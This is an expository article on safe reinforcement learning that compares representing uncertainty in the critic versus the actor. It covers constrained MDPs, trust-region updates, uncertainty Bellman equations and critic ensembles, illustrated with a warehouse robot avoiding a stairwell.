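# Uncertainty in the critic and in the actor in safe reinforcement learning

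## Actors, critics and the two kinds of uncertainty

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's controller, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning also limits the harm the agent may do. A delivery robot, for example, should arrive quickly without running into people. Most current methods train neural networks, which usually start from random weights and so initially hold no information about which actions are dangerous. The agent has to act on poor estimates while it gathers the data to improve them. Methods for making it cautious in the meantime differ in where they track the uncertainty of those estimates.

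### Rewards, costs and critics

At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. This is a Markov decision process. The usual way to add safety goes back to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman and has, according to Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, become the prevalent formalism of the field. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has a second signal, the cost c, and a limit d on it:

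maximise J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Here π is the policy, which gives each state a probability distribution over actions. E averages over the randomness in the policy and the environment, and the discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards and costs count less. The designer decides what counts as a cost. If c is 1 when the agent enters a failure state that ends the episode, and 0 otherwise, C(π) is roughly the probability of failure. The limit applies to an average, so a policy that is disastrous in one episode out of 100 and harmless in the rest may still satisfy it.

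One could instead subtract a fixed penalty for accidents from the reward, but the penalty may be too small to prevent them. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of test environments, gives the example of a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. In the constrained version, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

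The adjustable fine is a Lagrange multiplier, λ. Training looks for the policy that maximises, and the λ ≥ 0 that minimises, the Lagrangian

J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

After each policy update, the algorithm changes the penalty λ in proportion to C(π) − d, so λ rises while the agent exceeds its limit and falls, but never below zero, while the agent is below it. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that the agent may break the limit for as long as λ is too small, and that it learns slowly if λ starts too large.

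The network that holds the policy is the actor, and θ stands for its parameters. A critic is a second network that predicts what will follow. It estimates V(s), the expected future total from state s, or Q(s, a), the same total when the agent first takes action a. The difference is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action's advantage measures how much better or worse it is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Safe actor-critic methods usually train one critic for reward and another for cost. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the actor should increase the reward advantage and decrease the cost advantage. Suppose a shortcut has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 0.1. If λ, the weight on cost, is 10, the combined advantage is 2 − 10 × 0.1 = 1, and the update makes the shortcut more likely. If λ is 30, the combined advantage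 is −1, and the update makes the shortcut less likely. An error of 0.15 in the cost advantage could reverse either result, which is why so much work on safety concentrates on the network used to estimate it, called the cost critic or safety critic.

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) defines on-policy methods as those that learn only from data generated by the current policy, and off-policy methods as those that also reuse data from other policies. On-policy learning uses data inefficiently because each update needs new experience, and collecting it on a real robot brings new risk. However, the data describe the policy that is currently acting. An off-policy learner learns more from each accident, but it has to estimate the effects of one policy from the behaviour of another.

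### Safe exploration and a safe final policy

The constraint C(π) ≤ d applies to one policy, usually the final one. Training produces a long sequence of policies, each of which acts in the environment to collect data for the next. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the limit on the final policy from the cumulative cost of training, which is proportional to the sum of C(πᵢ) over all of these policies. For example, suppose a robot trains for 500 updates, with 20 driving episodes per update. If it collides in one episode out of ten for most of training and almost never at the end, the final policy passes its safety test, but training has caused nearly a thousand collisions.

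In a simulator those collisions do no harm, and only the final policy matters. Safe exploration, which means keeping failures rare during training, is necessary when the agent learns in the real world, either because no simulator is accurate enough or because the agent must keep adapting after release.

Researchers hold safe exploration to two standards. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, require every interaction to satisfy the constraints. They note that an agent with no prior knowledge of its environment can discover unsafe transitions only by making them, so their method starts from a rough model whose errors have known bounds. Deep networks that begin with random weights and no such model cannot meet this standard, so the realistic aim for them is fewer failures.

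Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure that aim by the cost rate, the total cost of an entire training run divided by its number of steps. They concede that a run with widely varying costs can have the same rate as a steady one, and that a very long run can have a low rate despite a bad beginning. Mani and colleagues add a second aim of making very high-cost episodes rare, since an average can hide those too.

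### Two kinds of uncertainty

A warehouse robot might drive past two dangers. One is a floor near the loading door that is often wet. The robot has crossed it 10,000 times and slipped 200 times. The other is an open stairwell at the far end of the building, which the robot has passed three times without falling in.

The robot's estimated risk of slipping on the wet floor is 2%, with a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points, and another thousand crossings would hardly change the estimate. But nobody can predict whether the robot will slip on the next crossing. This remaining randomness is aleatoric uncertainty. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) attributes it, in reinforcement learning, to randomness in the rewards, the environment's transitions and the policy's choice of actions.

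Three safe passes at the stairwell are only weak evidence that the risk of a fall is low, because they would happen one time in eight even if the risk on each pass were 50%. Uncertainty that comes from a lack of data is called epistemic, and more experience reduces it. Bayesian methods express it as a posterior, the probability distribution over an unknown quantity given the data. If every fall risk from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand, the posterior after three safe passes has a mean of 20% and leaves a 5% chance that the true risk exceeds 53%. Three hundred more safe passes would lower the mean to about 0.3%.

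Pessimism means using an estimate that is deliberately worse than the average one, for instance planning as if the risk at the stairwell were 53%. This keeps the robot away from the stairwell until it has better evidence, but that evidence comes from passing the stairwell. At the wet floor, waiting for evidence doesn't help, because more data will not make the floor less slippery. Caution may still be right there, but the reason would be the known risk of slipping rather than a lack of data.

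The line between the two kinds depends on what is measured. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classifiers, observes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. If the robot had a moisture sensor, for example, it could predict part of what had looked like chance. Epistemic uncertainty is also hard to measure. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes approximating it by counting visits to each state, which works when there are few states. But a robot that sees through a camera almost never encounters exactly the same state twice. Its networks generalise from similar states, so it needs another measure of how far to trust that generalisation.

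### How far one update may go

The actor improves by small changes to θ, and several of the methods that try to make those changes cautious build on one algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), from Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. Its starting point is a practical problem. The gain from a new policy depends on the states that the new policy will visit, and no data from it exist yet. TRPO maximises a substitute, the surrogate objective, which uses states and actions from the current policy with parameters θ₀:

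L(θ) = E[ π(a|s; θ) / π(a|s; θ₀) · A(s, a) ]

The ratio is how many times as likely the new policy is to take the action as the old policy. In a safe method, A can be the combined advantage of reward and cost.

The surrogate is accurate only near θ₀. A change that makes the robot turn one aisle earlier may bring it to the stairwell far more often, and L(θ), computed on the old mix of states, misses the effect. Schulman and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true performance: the surrogate's prediction minus a penalty that grows with the distance between the policies. With γ = 0.99 the coefficient of that penalty is nearly 40,000 times the largest advantage, so an algorithm that obeyed the bound would barely move. They set a limit on the distance instead, the trust region:

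E[ KL( π(·|s; θ₀) ‖ π(·|s; θ) ) ] ≤ δ

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. The theory uses the largest divergence in any state, but TRPO uses the average over visited states because that average can be computed.

Distance in parameters is a bad guide to distance between policies. Suppose the actor steers by drawing an angle from a normal distribution, and an update shifts the mean by 0.1. If the standard deviation is 1, the KL divergence is 0.005. If it is 0.1, the same shift gives 0.5, a hundred times as much. The Fisher matrix F records this sensitivity for all parameters together. It is the average, over visited states and actions, of the outer product of the gradient of log π(a|s; θ) with itself, and for a small parameter change ε it gives

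KL ≈ ½ εᵀFε

Let g be the gradient of the surrogate at θ₀. The update now has to make gᵀε as large as possible while ½ εᵀFε stays within δ. At the optimum g must be proportional to Fε, so ε points along F⁻¹g, and using up the whole allowance fixes the length:

ε = √(2δ / (gᵀF⁻¹g)) · F⁻¹g

The direction F⁻¹g is the natural gradient. It moves far along parameters that hardly affect behaviour and only a little along those that affect it strongly. For an actor with 10,000 parameters, F has a hundred million entries, so implementations never write it out. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, they instead solve Fv = g approximately by the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of F with a vector. F may also have no inverse, and *LOCU* (2026) notes that a common remedy is to add a small amount to its diagonal. Because L and KL are both approximated, the computed step can overshoot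 the real trust region, so the algorithm shortens the step until the limit holds.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) adds the cost limit to the same scheme and gives a loose guarantee for every update: the new policy's cost exceeds the limit d by at most √(2δ)·γ·m/(1−γ)², where m is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is about 1,400 times m. The guarantee also assumes correct advantages, but in practice they are estimates. On the 18 constrained environments of Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues scored algorithms relative to one that ignored costs, whose scores were set to 1. Constrained policy optimization had a cost rate of 0.65, and TRPO with a plain Lagrange multiplier had 0.27, although it also earned less than half the reward.

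A trust region limits how much the policy changes, and the limit is the same whether the data behind the change are plentiful or scarce. Mani and colleagues therefore call the resulting step potentially overconfident. The problem is worse in rarely visited states, because the limit applies to the average change across all visited states. If the stairwell accounts for one visited state in a thousand, a drastic change of behaviour there, with a KL divergence of 5, adds only 0.005 to the average.

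### Where to represent the ignorance

The robot has passed the stairwell only three times but crossed the wet floor 10,000 times, so its estimates for the stairwell should be treated as less certain. A designer can represent this uncertainty in the critic, in a model of the environment or in the actor. The critic can predict a range of future costs at the stairwell instead of a single number. A model of the environment can include several possibilities for what happens near the edge. *EUBRL* (2025), for example, keeps a probability distribution over transition and reward parameters and measures how much its members disagree. The actor can have a distribution over its weights θ, on the view that three passes are compatible with many settings of the weights, some of which steer too close to the edge. An exact posterior almost always takes too much computation, as Brunke and colleagues note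 for states, dynamics and total cost, so in practice each option requires an approximation.

Uncertainty in the critic affects the policy only through the values and advantages the critic supplies, so if the critic assigns the stairwell a wrong value with low uncertainty, the policy is trained on that error. Uncertainty in the actor can change the policy update directly, but the advantages in that update still come from a critic or from sampled returns, and they carry any errors those contain. Most methods represent uncertainty in the critic, and Mani and colleagues see a gap in work on the actor. The open question is whether moving the uncertainty from the critic to the actor reduces the number of falls during training, and how much reward is lost by doing so.

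## Why uncertainty is usually attached to the value function

Designers put uncertainty in the critic mainly because it is convenient. A critic learns by regression, in which training moves its output towards a number, such as the total cost that followed an action. Statisticians have long had tools for judging the error of such a fit, and *Bayesian Bellman Operators* (Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson, 2021) describes how Bayesian methods for learning values use them. If each observed total is the true value Q(s, a) plus noise, the data give a posterior over Q(s, a). The actor has no comparable list of correct answers to fit.

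The critic's output is also a single number in units of reward or cost, so an error bar on it has a plain meaning. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train several cost critics that differ only in their initial weights, and replace the average prediction with

mean + k · standard deviation

Suppose five critics predict that passing the stairwell will cost 4, 5, 5, 6 and 10. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 2.1, so the pessimistic estimate, which is the mean plus k = 2 standard deviations, is 10.2. If the limit is 8, the action is acceptable under the mean but not under the pessimistic estimate. Wu and colleagues point out that accuracy matters more for costs than for rewards. A reward critic can be far off and still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly, but the algorithm compares the cost estimate with a fixed limit,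 so a small error can move the Lagrange multiplier in the wrong direction.

Finally, the actor learns through the critic. In many off-policy methods, the policy gradient is the derivative of Q with respect to the action, multiplied by the derivative of the action with respect to the policy parameters θ. Replacing Q with a pessimistic estimate therefore steers the policy away from poorly known actions without changing the update rule. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the sign of the coefficient on the uncertainty term determines whether the estimate is an upper or a lower bound. Many of the methods come from research on exploration, where the agent seeks out what it does not know, and safety researchers could reuse them by changing the sign.

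Some pessimism is needed to cancel a bias. The actor is trained to choose actions with low predicted cost, so it tends to choose ones whose cost the critic has underestimated. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and the critic's estimate of each is off by +2 or −2 with equal chance. The lower estimate is then 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, which averages 9. Wu and colleagues found that a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic, a widely used off-policy algorithm, severely underestimated cost and complied poorly with the cost limit. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) gives this bias as one reason most safe methods are still on-policy.

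### Four routes to behaviour

The most direct use of an uncertain value is a penalty in the objective. Q-Uncertainty Soft Actor-Critic (QU-SAC), from Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, trains the actor to maximise

Q̄(s, a) + κ √U(s, a)

along with a term that keeps its actions varied. Q̄ is the average predicted reward, U its epistemic variance, and κ is negative for a cautious agent. With κ = −1, an action worth 10 with a standard deviation of 4 scores 6, and loses to an action worth 7 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

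A designer can instead tighten the constraint, as Wu and colleagues do by requiring the pessimistic cost to stay below d. If k standard deviations come to 4.2 and the limit is 8, the average predicted cost must stay below 3.8. In the Lagrangian, this adds an uncertainty penalty with weight λk, which disappears when λ falls to zero. The tighter constraint permits fewer policies, and Wu and colleagues warn that tuning k controls the margin only roughly because the critics' disagreement is unstable. Their full method therefore also stabilises training near the limit, so that data accumulate there and the margin shrinks. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), which learns from recorded data, compares the same kind of bound with the budget to decide which objective to optimise.

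Filters check the actor's proposed actions without changing the actor. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter to an agent that adapts from its history with frozen weights. For each candidate action, the filter takes the highest prediction among several cost critics and subtracts it from the budget left in the episode to get a margin. In the stairwell example, the highest prediction is 10, so with 8 left the margin is −2. A hard filter would forbid the action, but Kwon and colleagues prefer a soft one, which multiplies the action's weight by e⁻², about 0.14, because a hard threshold is sensitive to critic errors and needs a fallback when no candidate passes. After a short period of adaptation, the filtered agent earned more than a strong baseline in four of five benchmarks, and its average cost was equal or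 lower in all five.

The last route is to switch to another policy. *Recovery RL* (2020) trains one policy for the task and another to lead the agent back to safety. Its critic estimates the discounted probability of a future violation, which *SafeRL-Kit* (2022) writes as

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The recovery policy takes over when this estimate passes a threshold. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, make such a switch explicitly pessimistic. They start from a cautious policy that is already safe, learn a model of the environment, and add a multiple of the model's uncertainty to the cost at every step. If the cost so far plus this inflated prediction reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over. They prove that, with high probability, every training episode respects the expected-cost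 limit. The proof needs a cautious policy that really is safe, smooth dynamics with known constants, and error bars on the model that contain the truth. The uncertainty multiple it prescribes includes the factor γ/(1−γ), which is 99 when γ = 0.99.

Penalties and tighter constraints change behaviour only as fast as the actor learns. A filter or switch acts on the next action no matter how bad the actor is, so it depends entirely on the critic.

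### Targets made of the critic's own predictions

The regression argument assumed that the critic sees the full cost that followed each action. Waiting for full totals is slow, and the totals are noisy, so most critics learn from temporal-difference targets, here for cost:

c + γ Q(s′, a′)

One observed cost goes in, and the critic's own prediction stands in for everything afterwards. This is bootstrapping.

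Suppose the robot has driven down a corridor 1,000 times but continued past the stairwell only three times. An off-policy critic evaluating a policy that always continues has 1,000 targets for the corridor, all of which include the same estimate for the stairwell. Because the targets agree, an ordinary regression would give a very small error for the corridor, even though the prediction there depends on only three trips past the stairwell.

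Fellows and colleagues argue that such methods compute a posterior over Bellman operators. A Bellman operator updates value estimates by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of what follows. The agent learns about this single step from the data, given its current guess of the later values. Fellows and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the posterior settles on the true operator, or on the closest one the network can represent. When the agent has made three passes at the stairwell, the question is how to carry its uncertainty there back to its value estimates for the corridor.

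### The uncertainty Bellman equation

*The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues, 2017) propagates uncertainty backward from later states to earlier ones, as is done with value. The uncertainty at a state is the local uncertainty, which comes from lack of data about the next step, plus the expected uncertainty of the next state. The equation uses variances rather than standard deviations because the variances of independent errors add up. If a path has ten steps and each reward estimate has an independent variance of 0.1, the total has a variance of 1 and therefore a standard deviation of 1. Adding the ten standard deviations would give 3.2 instead, so exploration bonuses calculated that way overrate long paths. Using the equation for exploration in place of random actions improved a standard algorithm on 51 of 57 Atari games. *Count Counts* (2025)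 adapts the equation to reasoning by language models, where the next state is known exactly and only the rewards are uncertain.

O'Donoghue and colleagues prove only that their solution is at least as large as the true variance. Luis and colleagues found out where the excess comes from, a result they first published in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023). They start from a later, tighter version of the equation:

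W(s) = γ² w(s) + γ² E[W(s′)]

Here w(s) is the variance of the expected next value across all plausible transition probabilities, with the later values fixed at their averages.

To see the problem, suppose a robot sets out for a loading bay and reaches it with probability 0.6 or 0.7. Once there, it hits a pallet with probability 0.4 or 0.5, at a cost of 100. Given the data, all four combinations of these probabilities are equally likely. The discount factor γ is 1.

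- In the bay, the expected cost is 40 or 50. The mean is 45 and the variance 25.
- At the start, the expected cost is 24, 28, 30 or 35. The mean is 29.25 and the true variance 15.7.
- The local part at the start is the variance of the probability of arrival, 0.0025, times 45², which is 5.1.
- The equation adds the bay's variance times the average probability of reaching it, 0.65 × 25 = 16.25, for a total of 21.3.

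The result is 36% too high, and Luis and colleagues report the same two totals, 15.7 and 21.3, for a toy problem of their own. The mistake is multiplying the variance by 0.65 in the last step. If the estimate for the bay is off by 5, the estimate at the start is off by only 0.65 × 5 = 3.25, because the robot doesn't always get there. The variance should therefore be multiplied by about 0.65², which gives 10.6. Using 0.65 treats some of the randomness in whether the robot arrives, which is aleatoric, as epistemic. Luis and colleagues subtract exactly this excess from w(s) and prove that the solution then equals the posterior variance. In the example, the corrected local part is −0.6, so the total is −0.6 + 16.25, or 15.7.

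For a safety critic, the older bound errs on the side of caution. With k = 1, it gives a pessimistic cost of 33.9, compared with 33.2 under the exact variance. Ignoring the uncertainty in the target, as the regression did in the corridor, is more dangerous because it leaves only the local variance of 5.1 and lowers the pessimistic cost to 31.5.

The exact result assumes that the agent never visits a state twice in an episode, which can be ensured by including the time step in the state, and that learning about one transition gives no information about another. Neural networks violate the second assumption because they generalise. Luis and colleagues also found that the local term was often around 0.001 in practice, too small to train a network on. In QU-SAC they replaced it with the variance of several critics' predictions, and propagating that variance again gives an upper bound instead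 of an exact value. On 12 sets of recorded data from simulated robots, QU-SAC averaged a score of 70.2, compared with 66.8 for their version of MOPO, an earlier method with an uncertainty penalty, and 79.3 for the best method in the comparison. The scores measure reward, and the agents did not explore, so the results provide little evidence about accidents during training.

### Whether the uncertainty settles

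QU-SAC learns a model of the environment, but methods without one often keep a distribution over values and update it in rounds, each time fitting new values to targets drawn from the current distribution. In *Epistemic Bellman Operators*, van der Vaart, Spaan and Yorke-Smith (2025) observe that this process had no guarantee of converging. They describe each round as an operator on distributions that draws a set of values, applies the ordinary Bellman update and adds random noise to account for the local lack of data. They prove that this operator is a contraction, meaning that each round brings any two starting distributions closer together, so repeated rounds converge to the same distribution from any start.

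For a fixed policy, and noise that averages zero, the mean of that distribution is the ordinary value estimate. Its spread can be large. In a single state that leads back to itself, with local variance σ², the final variance v must satisfy v = σ² + γ²v, so

v = σ² / (1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.99 this is about 50σ², and the standard deviation is seven times the local one.

The theorem does not show that the final distribution is correct, because that depends on the noise the designer adds. It also applies only to exact distributions, which networks approximate. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, still describe the deep versions as brittle. In their tests, uncertainty collapsed in the gaps between data, and random components meant to keep the critics diverse leaked into the targets as noise. Training the average value and the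 uncertainty with separate losses made the uncertainty a better guide to the critic's actual errors. The study aimed to improve exploration and did not test safety.

### What an uncertain value leaves out

Even an exact solution of the uncertainty Bellman equation describes one fixed policy. The posterior covers the possible environments, while the policy parameters θ are held fixed. The variance therefore measures uncertainty about the consequences of the agent's current behaviour, but does not show whether slightly different data would have led to a different θ or a different next update.

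Suppose a robot falls in 2% of its episodes and updates its policy after every 20. About two thirds of the batches contain no fall. An on-policy update raises or lowers the probabilities of the actions in its batch, so a batch without a fall offers no direct evidence against the action that causes one. Two batches from the same policy can therefore push θ in quite different directions, and the critic's error bar on the stairwell's cost does not measure that difference. Mani and colleagues point out that critic-side methods quantify the variability of returns but do not give the optimiser a usable measure of the actor's uncertainty.

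Critic uncertainty can at least influence the size of an update. Proximal policy optimization, a simpler relative of TRPO, removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, typically 20%. van der Vaart and colleagues vary that fraction between 10% and 40%, making it larger where several critics' estimates of the advantage agree and smaller where they disagree. Across 16 small environments, none of which measured safety, this improved learning in several and did not greatly harm it in the others. But the critics' estimates can agree for every action in a batch that contains no falls, and the method then allows larger changes to the policy.

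A filter or a switch can limit the harm from an unreliable actor by stopping its bad actions, but only if the critic is reliable. Li and colleagues use cost critics to limit how far the agent explores, and they concede that their method does not effectively control the cost of collecting data when the critics are unreliable, especially early in training. The actor is also least reliable early in training.

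## Ensembles and dropout: reading uncertainty from disagreement

A filter or a pessimistic objective needs an error bar on the critic's prediction, but an ordinary network outputs only the prediction. The error bar usually comes from making several predictions for the same state and action and measuring how far apart they are. An ensemble uses several networks to make these predictions, while Monte Carlo dropout uses one network and switches off random parts of it. Both methods are easy to add to an existing critic, but their predictions can agree even where data are scarce.

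### Why separately trained critics disagree

*Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) describes a deep ensemble as a set of networks that share an architecture, a data set and a training objective, and differ only in their random initial weights. Training brings their predictions closer together where there are data, but elsewhere each network keeps part of its initial function, so the predictions still differ.

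How far apart the networks stay depends on how they generalise. Suppose that before training, their values for a familiar spot in the corridor and for the nearby stairwell have a correlation of 0.9, and that a correction learned in the corridor carries over to the stairwell at 90% strength. Fitting the corridor value then leaves √(1 − 0.9²), or 44%, of the original spread at the stairwell. If both numbers were 0.1, 99.5% would remain. The spread therefore depends on which places the architecture treats as similar. If the stairwell looks like ordinary floor in the camera image, the networks may agree about its value without having been trained on a fall.

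Bootstrapping adds a second source of variety by training each network on a random resample of the data, drawn with replacement. An accident that appears once in the data is missing from about 37% of these resamples, and the networks trained without it tend to predict a lower risk than the others.

Suppose five safety critics estimate the probability that driving past the stairwell ends in a fall as 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30. The mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation is also about 0.10. A filter that blocks every action with an estimated probability above 0.15 lets the robot pass if the filter uses the mean. It stops the robot if it uses the mean plus one standard deviation (0.20) or the highest prediction (0.30). If all five critics had predicted 0.10, the spread would be zero and the robot would pass under any of these rules. The spread between average predictions does not include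 aleatoric uncertainty. An ensemble can represent both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty if each critic outputs a distribution of costs.

Without the one critic that predicted 0.30, the mean in this example would be 0.05 and the standard deviation 0.03, and the filter would let the robot through. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation calculated from only five of them is typically off by about 35%, compared with about 10% for 50. If the designer uses the most extreme prediction instead, adding networks makes the agent more cautious even when the data have not changed. The highest of five normal draws lies on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 100 lies 2.5 above it.

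### When there has been no accident yet

If an agent has never had an accident, its cost critics have only zeros to learn from. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) describes the same problem for rewards. If the agent has never received a reward, bootstrapped networks may learn to predict zero in every state. Resampling the data doesn't help, because every resample also contains only zeros. In a safety ensemble, every critic would then predict zero risk at a hazard such as a stairwell, and there would be no disagreement to indicate uncertainty.

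To fix this, Osband and colleagues give each member of the ensemble a second network, called a prior function, with random weights that never change. The member's prediction is the sum of the trained network and the fixed one. Training makes the sum fit the data, so the members agree at states the agent has visited. At other states, the fixed networks make their predictions differ. Osband and colleagues prove that for linear models with normally distributed noise, this procedure, together with random noise added to the data, draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, but deep networks have no such guarantee.

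The experiments tested prior functions as a way to drive exploration. In one task, the agent had to swing up a pole and balance it, with a small penalty for every movement and a reward only when the pole was upright and centred. Only the ensemble with prior functions ever earned a positive total, because the other methods gave the agent no reason to try actions that were penalized. The experiments did not measure whether disagreement within the ensemble would also make a cautious agent safer.

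### Shared targets

Each critic in an ensemble needs temporal-difference targets, and the designer has to choose whose predictions go into them. With independent targets, critic i learns only from its own estimate of the next state:

yᵢ = c + γ Qᵢ(s′, a′)

With a shared target, every critic learns from the same pessimistic number:

y = c + γ [ mean of Q(s′, a′) + k · standard deviation of Q(s′, a′) ]

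Some methods replace the expression in brackets with the most extreme prediction. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that shared targets were the most common choice. Shared targets also look like the safer choice, because they build pessimism into every step.

The five critics from the earlier example estimate the cost of passing the stairwell at 4, 5, 5, 6 and 10. The corridor leading there adds no cost, and γ is 1. With independent targets, the critics learn the same five values for the corridor, with the same standard deviation of 2.1. With a shared target and k = 2, all five learn the value 10.2 for the corridor, so their spread there is zero. The estimate is still pessimistic, but anything that uses the spread to measure uncertainty, such as a filter or an exploration rule, will wrongly treat the corridor's cost as certain.

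The level can also be wrong. Ghasemipour and colleagues analyse infinitely wide networks, for which the final predictions have an exact formula. Let δ stand for the part of each network's initial error that the data do not remove in a single step of learning. Let C describe how strongly a value learned at one recorded state and action affects the prediction at another, and let B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + … carry errors back through all later steps. The amount of pessimism is then

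- with independent targets, √E[(Bδ)²]
- with shared targets, B √E[δ²]

where E averages over the networks. Independent training carries each network's own error back and then measures the spread. Shared training measures the spread first and carries that back. If every entry in B is positive, the shared version is at least as pessimistic as the independent one, because it adds standard deviations, the same mistake that O'Donoghue and colleagues avoid on long paths.

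Some entries in B can be negative, however, because networks extrapolate. If a straight line passes through the values at 1 metre and 2 metres, its prediction at 3 metres is twice the second value minus the first, so raising the first lowers the prediction. Suppose a prediction depends on two later states with weights 1 and −0.5 and spreads 1 and 3. The shared formula gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the supposedly pessimistic cost would be 0.5 below the average estimate. If the two errors are unrelated, the independent formula gives √(1 + 2.25) ≈ 1.8. This formula never gives a negative result, because it takes the square root of an average square.

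Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated linear critics on small random data sets to check that the problem was not limited to infinite networks. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, removed the runs in which learning would diverge, and found such a bonus for at least one state and action in 221 of the remaining runs.

In practice, independent targets did much better than shared ones on the hardest of their benchmarks, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze after learning only from recordings of aimless walks. Their algorithm, Model Standard-deviation Gradients, trains the critics on independent targets and the actor on the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. With 64 critics, it scored 72.6 and 71.4 on the two large-maze data sets, compared with 39.6 and 47.5 for the best earlier method they list. Versions with shared targets differed by only two lines of code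 but failed completely with both 4 and 64 critics. On easier walking tasks, a shared minimum over 4 critics did as well as independent targets, but its performance dropped on 7 of 12 data sets when the ensemble grew to 64.

The ensemble's spread is more useful for ranking actions by how well the agent knows them than as a literal margin of error. The multiples that worked best in the mazes were 4 and 8 standard deviations, yet if the spread were the true standard deviation of a normal posterior, 4 would already cover all but about one case in 30,000. On recordings with little variety, such as those made only by an expert, the ensemble also needed an extra term that lowers the value of actions missing from the data. Ghasemipour and colleagues attribute this to the lack of bad actions for the critics to learn from. A safe agent that avoids danger well will collect data with the same gap.

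### From the minimum to a set of plausible values

Many methods that learn from recorded data use the critics' lowest reward prediction for each action separately. *Soft actor-critic with N critics* (SAC-N) is the standard example. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that this rule discards information in the critics' predictions about several actions together.

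Suppose a forklift blocks one of two aisles. The first critic assigns a value of 10 to the left aisle and 2 to the right, and the second does the reverse. Taking the minimum for each aisle separately gives 2 for both, so every policy is worth 2, even though neither critic predicts that both aisles are blocked. Both critics assign a value of 6 to choosing an aisle by coin toss.

Their method, Epistemic Robust Soft Actor-Critic, replaces the minimum with a set of plausible value vectors, each of which gives a value to every action in the state. It then evaluates the policy on the worst vector in the set. The set can have three shapes:

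- A box allows any combination of values between each action's lowest and highest prediction. Chenreddy and Delage prove that this reproduces SAC-N.
- A convex hull allows only the critics' own vectors and mixtures of them. In the example it values the coin toss at 6, and a policy that goes left 90% of the time at 2.8.
- An ellipsoid uses the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the predictions. If π is the vector of action probabilities and r the chosen radius, the policy is worth π·μ − r √(πᵀΣπ).

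The last formula also subtracts a multiple of a standard deviation from a mean, but it computes the standard deviation for the whole policy, so errors that cancel across actions no longer count as uncertainty. For an agent with a cost limit, this is correct only for the average. Choosing an aisle by coin toss hedges against not knowing where the forklift is, but it still sends the robot into the blocked aisle half the time.

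The experiments use recorded data and measure reward on a scale where a reference policy scores 100. The shape of the set mattered most when data were scarce. In a lunar landing task with 1,000 recorded steps, the box scored 69, the hull 74 and the ellipsoid 97. With 100,000 steps, the scores were 98, 100 and 104. In RiverSwim, a small problem in which the agent must swim against a current, the box scored 47 and the ellipsoid 60 with ten recorded steps per state, but there was no difference with a thousand. When a risk-averse policy had collected the ten steps per state, the ellipsoid led by only 52 to 49. The newer method also beat SAC-N in all five Atari games tested, but methods without an ensemble beat it in three of them.

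An ellipsoid covering 90% of the sampled predictions generally did better than one covering all of them, probably because it left out outlying critics. Leaving them out is sensible when the aim is a high average reward. In the stairwell example, though, the outlier is the one critic that predicts a 30% chance of a fall, and leaving it out lets the robot pass.

The method also keeps a common target for all critics. Chenreddy and Delage note that the training objective allows all the predictions to collapse to a single value, so it needs early stopping, fixed random priors or a similar device to keep them apart. Better sets make better use of the critics' disagreement but don't ensure that it reflects a lack of data.

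### Dropout at prediction time

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. At every training step it switches off a random subset of the network's units, so that no unit relies too much on particular others. Designers normally turn dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. It runs the same input through the network perhaps 20 or 100 times, with different units missing each time, and takes the standard deviation of the outputs as the uncertainty. The method needs only one trained network.

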